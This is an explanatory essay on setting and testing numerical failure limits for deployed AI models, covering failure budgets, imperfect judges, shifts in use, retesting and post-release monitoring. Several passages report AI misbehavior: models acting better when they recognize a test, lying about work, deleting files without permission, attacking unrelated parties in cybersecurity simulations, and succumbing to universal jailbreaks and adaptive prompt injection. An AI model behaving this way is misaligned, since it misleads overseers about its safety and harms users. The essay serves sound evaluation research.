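Another advantage of capability thresholds is that they often replace a rare event with a common one. To decide whether a model can help someone make a weapon, testers can ask it to try. If it succeeds about half the time, they can measure its success rate to within ten percentage points using around 100 independent attempts. If it can't do the task at all, the developer doesn't need to know how often a user would get past the model's safeguards.

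This advantage disappears once a model crosses a threshold, as the newest models are doing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Both companies respond with stronger safeguards. Safety then depends on how often those safeguards fail, and such failures are again rare events.

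### The case against

Developers are hard to compare when they describe risk in words, because two companies can both call a risk "low" even if one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the existing requirements give companies considerable discretion, and that the companies' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

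Forecasts made in words also make mistakes harder to detect. If a developer forecasts ten failures in a million uses and monitoring finds 200, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 20. A forecast of "rare" could fit either result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) makes a similar point: "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." One of OpenAI's methods, simulating deployment, already produces forecasts that the company can check after release.

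Developers can test numerical limits on more common failures, even if nobody can test a limit of one in a billion. They can count how often a model lies about its work or deletes files without permission, and a few hundred thousand trials are enough to certify rates as low as one in 100,000. The trials have to resemble real use. For models that work on long tasks, OpenAI recommends that evaluations match both the mix of tasks and their length. For these failures, a limit stated only in words omits a rate that the developer could measure.

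## A deployment test worked through

An assistant handles a billion uses a month, and its developer wants to release a new version. A fixed percentage such as AILuminate's 0.1% doesn't account for how much people use a system, so the developer and the regulator start from the number of failures they could tolerate.

### Setting the limit

A failure budget is the expected number of failures per month that they will accept. Dividing it by the deployment volume N gives the highest acceptable failure rate:

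p_max = budget ÷ N.

| Failure | Budget per month | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as an insulting reply | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Catastrophic, such as advice that leads to mass deaths | 0.01 | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

A catastrophic budget of 0.01 means about one event every eight years, or an 11% chance of at least one in any given year. Many regulators would want a smaller budget, but even this one is far too small to verify by testing.

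The last column gives the test size required by the rule of three, 3/p_max, which equals 3N/budget. This is 0.03% of a month's use for the minor failure and 300 months' use, or 25 years, for the catastrophic one. Whenever the budget is below three failures, the test must be larger than the deployment.

The limit also depends on the volume. If use doubles to two billion a month, the same budget allows only one minor failure in 200,000 uses. An approval should therefore state the volume it covers.

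### The release decision

For its trials, the developer takes a random sample of recent conversations and has the new version write the next reply in each, as Williams and colleagues do. A million trials produce two minor failures. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 6.3 in a million, below the limit of 10 in a million, so the system passes. It would still have passed with four failures, but not with five, because the bound would then be 10.5 in a million.

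The same million trials produce no catastrophic failures. The bound on that rate is three in a million, or 3,000 catastrophes a month.

A good system can fail the test by bad luck, and the developer should calculate how often before choosing a plan. The table gives the chance of passing under three plans, each of which passes a system exactly at the limit no more than 5% of the time:

| True failure rate | 300,000 trials, no failures allowed | 1 million trials, up to 4 | 3 million trials, up to 20 |
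|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Half the limit | 22% | 44% | 92% |
| A third of the limit | 37% | 76% | 99.8% |
| A tenth of the limit | 74% | 99.6% | practically 100% |

Under the shortest plan, a system three times better than required fails the test nearly two times out of three, and one ten times better fails about a quarter of the time. All three plans protect the public about equally well, so a regulator can leave the choice to the developer, who pays for the extra trials and the failed tests of good systems. The developer has to choose before testing starts.

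### Where the relative margin belongs

Two failures in a million trials are enough for a release decision but give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. The exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 failures per million, a factor of 30. If another version failed five times in its own million trials, the developer could not conclude that it was worse. If two equally safe versions had seven failures between them, the second would have five or more of them about 23% of the time.

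Comparing versions and deciding how many people to hire for monitoring both require a relative margin, but only for rates high enough to matter. Suppose the support team can handle 2,000 minor failures a month without extra staff. The developer can then set the crossover rate at two in a million. Above it, the estimate has to be within 50% of the true rate. Below it, an absolute margin of one in a million is enough. The full acceptance criterion has two parts:

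- **Release:** the 95% upper bound is no higher than 10 in a million.
- **Planning:** the estimate is within one in a million or 50% of the true rate, with 95% confidence.

The planning part requires about 17 million trials by Chen's rule, or about 8 million by the normal approximation. It doesn't have to delay the release, because the developer can collect most of the trials from real use afterward.

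The relative margin can't replace the upper bound. A system that fails 1% of the time will cause 10 million failures a month, but it meets a 50% relative margin if the developer measures its failure rate to within 10%. A system with no failures in 3 million trials has an upper bound of one in a million, a tenth of the allowed rate, but its estimate of zero fails any relative margin below 100%. A regulator who used the relative margin instead of the upper bound would approve the first system and reject the second.

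### Correcting for the judge

These figures assume a perfect judge. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The share of all responses flagged is then

r = sp + f(1 − p), which gives p = (r − f)/(s − f).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build a confidence interval around this correction, which dates from 1978. They estimate s and f from responses that people have also labeled. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same relationship for a pass-or-fail test. They replace the limit p_max with f + (s − f)p_max, the share of responses the judge is expected to flag when a system is exactly at the limit. They then lower this threshold to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the judge.

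Both methods suit common failures better than rare ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labeled responses give an interval less than ten percentage points wide, but the limit in this test is 10,000 times smaller than that.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 (f = 0.001). In a million trials, a perfect system produces 1,000 flags on average and a system at the limit produces 1,009. The count has a standard deviation of about 32. Even if the developer knew s and f exactly, a system would need fewer than 957 flags to pass, and a perfect system would get that few about 9% of the time. Estimating f from 10,000 labeled responses would add a standard error of 316 flags per million, about 35 times the nine-flag difference between the two systems.

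The solution is to have people check every flag, which takes about 1,000 reviews per million trials. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge flagged some replies as attempts to sabotage safety research. People reviewed a subset of these, and every reply they checked was a false alarm.

Human review of the flags can't recover the failures the judge missed. Checking unflagged responses hardly helps either, because finding no failures in a sample of 3,000 would show only that fewer than one in 1,000 is a failure, and that bound is 100 times the limit. The developer has to test the judge on known failures instead, such as those from red-teaming. If it flags 90 out of 100, the exact 97.5% lower bound on s is 82%. Two confirmed failures in a million trials give a 97.5% upper bound of 7.2 in a million, and dividing that by 0.82 gives 8.8 in a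 million. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with at least 95% confidence. Feng and colleagues likewise suggest exact bounds for rare failures, where their normal approximation becomes less accurate.

The system still passes, but only if the judge is as good at catching new failures as known ones. That may be optimistic, since the known failures are the ones people noticed, and those may be easier to catch.

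### When people use the system differently

The test sample describes last month's use, and the new version may attract different users. Let T(x) be the probability of a use x in the test, D(x) its probability after release, and F(x) the chance that the system fails on it. The failure rate after release is

Σ D(x)F(x) = Σ [D(x)/T(x)] · T(x)F(x) ≤ W · Σ T(x)F(x),

where W is the largest value of D(x)/T(x). The last sum is the failure rate in the test, so multiplying the upper bound by W makes it valid for the new mix of uses. If no kind of use becomes more than twice as common, the bound at most doubles.

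Nobody can calculate this ratio for every possible prompt, so the developer would compare broad categories, such as coding or medical questions, and assume that the failure rate within each one stays the same.

Past releases suggest a plausible size for the correction. Williams and colleagues separated the errors in their GPT-5.4 forecasts into those caused by changed conversations and those caused by differences between the test environment and the real one. With a perfect test environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This isn't a direct measurement of W, and it comes from one release, but it is a reasonable starting point. For the two failures in a million trials, the bound then grows as follows:

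| Sources of error covered | Upper bound per million uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 6.3 | Pass |
| Sampling and missed failures | 8.8 | Pass |
| Sampling, missed failures and a 2.5-fold change in use | 22 | Fail |

The developer needs a larger test. With five million trials and up to eight confirmed failures, the final bound is 9.6 in a million. A system with a failure rate of one in a million would pass about 96% of the time. Five million trials is roughly seven times the sample that Williams and colleagues checked after GPT-5.4's release, so the test would be expensive but not unrealistic.

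No multiplier works for a use that was absent from the test, because T(x) is then zero and W is infinite. If new uses make up a share u of all uses, they can add at most u to the failure rate. Even if only one use in 100,000 is new, failures on those uses could take up the whole budget. A new feature, such as access to users' email, therefore needs its own test.

A larger sample also can't correct an unrealistic test environment. Differences between the test environment and real use caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts, including the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The company has since changed its sampling process and developed a more realistic way to simulate software tools. In a trial on coding sessions, another model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time before the improvements and 49.5% after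 them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's private conversation data. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat collection instead, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. An auditor could still use such data for a rough check, with a wider margin for changes in how people use the model.

### Models that recognize tests

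A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can pass even if its failure rate in use is far above the limit. Suppose it recognizes 99% of the trials and never fails in those. Only 10,000 of a million trials then show how it behaves in use, so the upper bound after a test with no failures is 300 in a million instead of three. This bound assumes that the model recognizes trials at random. If it recognizes exactly the trials in which it would otherwise fail, a test with no failures puts no upper bound on its failure rate in use.

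The evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found little effect in open-weight models and others in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests or took fewer covert actions. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a direct experiment in which nearly all the models showed less of the measured bias when a note added to each prompt said it was part of an evaluation.

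Progress is also hard to interpret when models recognize that they are being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, gave models simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they attacked parties unrelated to the task. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

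Tests built from real conversations are much harder to recognize as tests than traditional ones are. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labeled simulated deployments as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real conversations.

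Invented scenarios are harder to disguise. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a simulated test next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. Depending on the model, the test was chosen 1% to 14% of the time. Using extra computing to revise each step raised that range to 6% to 26%, still well below the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The researchers point out that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a lower limit on how often models recognize tests.

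Models can sometimes recognize a test from the task itself. Souly and colleagues simulated ordinary coding work so well that models could barely distinguish it from real sessions, but the models still recognized the sabotage tests. This may be unavoidable for dangerous situations that rarely occur in real use. If such a situation did occur in real use, the model might also suspect a test, which would make the simulation more representative than it seems.

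Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. For the acceptance criterion, this suggests that every failure should count against the system, whatever the model believed, but only trials that closely resemble real use should count toward the test size.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers' success rates change as they learn from failed attempts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, on one model, the best attacks against a range of defenses succeeded 21.7% of the time when they were fixed in advance and 41.8% when they could adapt.

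The rate can also change suddenly. Suppose one use in 100,000 is an attack, which makes 10,000 attacks a month, and 1% of them succeed, causing 100 failures. If an attacker publishes a method that always works, the same attacks cause 10,000 failures a month and use the entire budget, even though the model and the number of attackers haven't changed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found such "universal jailbreaks", which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested.

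Resistance to attackers is better measured by how much effort an attack takes. According to Computer Weekly, the institute's experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models and several hours a few generations later. A regulator could require that expert teams fail to find one within a stated number of hours. Each team counts as one trial, so if 20 teams all fail, the upper bound on the next team's chance of success is 14%. That is far too high for a failure rate, so the developer also needs a way to detect a successful attack and block it quickly.

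### What importance sampling can decide

A million ordinary trials are too few to test the catastrophic limit of one in 100 billion. A dangerous model could pass them without recognizing the test. The Alignment Research Center notes that a model could misbehave at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to cause a catastrophe eventually. If it failed once in a billion uses on average, it would have a 99.9% chance of completing a million trials without a failure and a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first month.

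Importance sampling can estimate rates this low, and it may be enough to justify refusing a release. Suppose it gives an unbiased estimate of one in a billion over the whole distribution of uses. Dividing that by 20, as for a single prompt, gives a 95% lower bound of five in 100 billion, which is five times the limit.

A single prompt can be enough to show that a model exceeds the failure limit. Suppose a search finds a prompt that makes up one in 10 million uses, and plain sampling shows that the model gives a catastrophic answer to it once in 1,000 attempts. That prompt contributes one failure in 10 billion uses, which is ten times the limit. Other prompts can only add to the total, so the tester doesn't need to know anything about them.

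A low estimate alone can't justify approval, because the search may have missed a kind of failure. If it missed a kind of use that always fails and makes up one in 10 billion uses, the true rate would be ten times the limit, however low the estimate. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but they warn that this can't find failures that old conversations would never trigger. Approval has to depend partly on other evidence, such as capability tests or separately verified safeguards.

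### Testing again after a fix

A developer whose system fails the test will usually try to fix it and test again. If the fixes don't work and the failure rate stays at the limit, the system has up to a 5% chance of passing each test at 95% confidence. After ten attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is up to about 40%.

The regulator can prevent this by dividing the 5% among the attempts in advance, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and half as much again for each later one. However many attempts the developer makes, the chance of ever approving a version at or above the limit is then at most 5%. With no failures allowed, the first test takes about 369,000 trials, and each later test takes about 69,000 more than the one before.

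Each attempt also needs new conversations, since the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. Similarly, Feng and colleagues say the developer should choose the judge using different data from the data used to measure its errors. The developer also has to tell the regulator about every attempt, including abandoned ones. Wu and Kawai count stopping at an arbitrary point, with the option of resuming later, as "optional stopping", and a developer who reports only the last test is doing much the same thing.

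### Monitoring after release

After release, the developer can apply the same judge and the same definition of failure to real conversations. Suppose it checks a random million of the 33 million uses each day. A system at the limit would produce ten minor failures a day in this sample. If an alarm goes off at 22 or more, such a system would trigger it by chance about once in four years. If the failure rate triples, the alarm has a 95% chance of going off the same day, after about 1,000 failures across all users, or a tenth of the monthly budget.

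The sample also provides the relative precision that the release test lacked. At the crossover rate of two in a million, eight days of monitoring record about 16 failures, enough for a relative margin of roughly 50%. A month of monitoring records 60 and narrows the margin to about 25%.

Monitoring has to continue for as long as the system is in use. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The measured rates are worth keeping because they can help predict the next model's rates. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the prediction was about as accurate overall as simulating the deployment. The simulation did better mainly on the kinds of misbehavior whose rates had changed substantially.

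New kinds of failure are harder to find because no judge is set up to detect them. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only new kinds more common than 2.9 in 100,000. Ruling out those more common than one in 100,000, the limit used here, would take about 2 million conversations.

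For catastrophic failures, monitoring is useful mainly as an alarm. A month without one gives an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a billion, which is 300 times the limit. But a system within the limit has at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month, so even one would be strong evidence that the system exceeds it. By then the harm has happened, so the developer should also investigate near misses, such as a dangerous answer that a safeguard blocked.

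### Do numerical limits give false assurance?

Feng and colleagues, who designed a statistical certificate, warn against relying too heavily on such certificates when the stakes are high. A regulator may read "below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence" as covering every kind of error, when it covers only sampling error. A developer may also focus on failures that are easy to count and neglect the rest.

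This is a good reason for the developer to publish each correction as well as the final number. Correcting for missed failures and changed use raises the bound from 6.3 to 22 in a million, so a reader who sees only the first figure would approve a system that should have failed. A critic who thinks use could change by a factor of five, instead of the published 2.5, can double the bound and see that the system no longer passes. The approval should expire when the volume, the model or its features change.

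The objection is strongest for catastrophic failures, because a developer might present a test with no catastrophes as evidence that the system meets the limit. Publishing the upper bound would prevent this. After five million trials without a catastrophe, the upper bound is about 600 catastrophes a month, or 60,000 times the limit.
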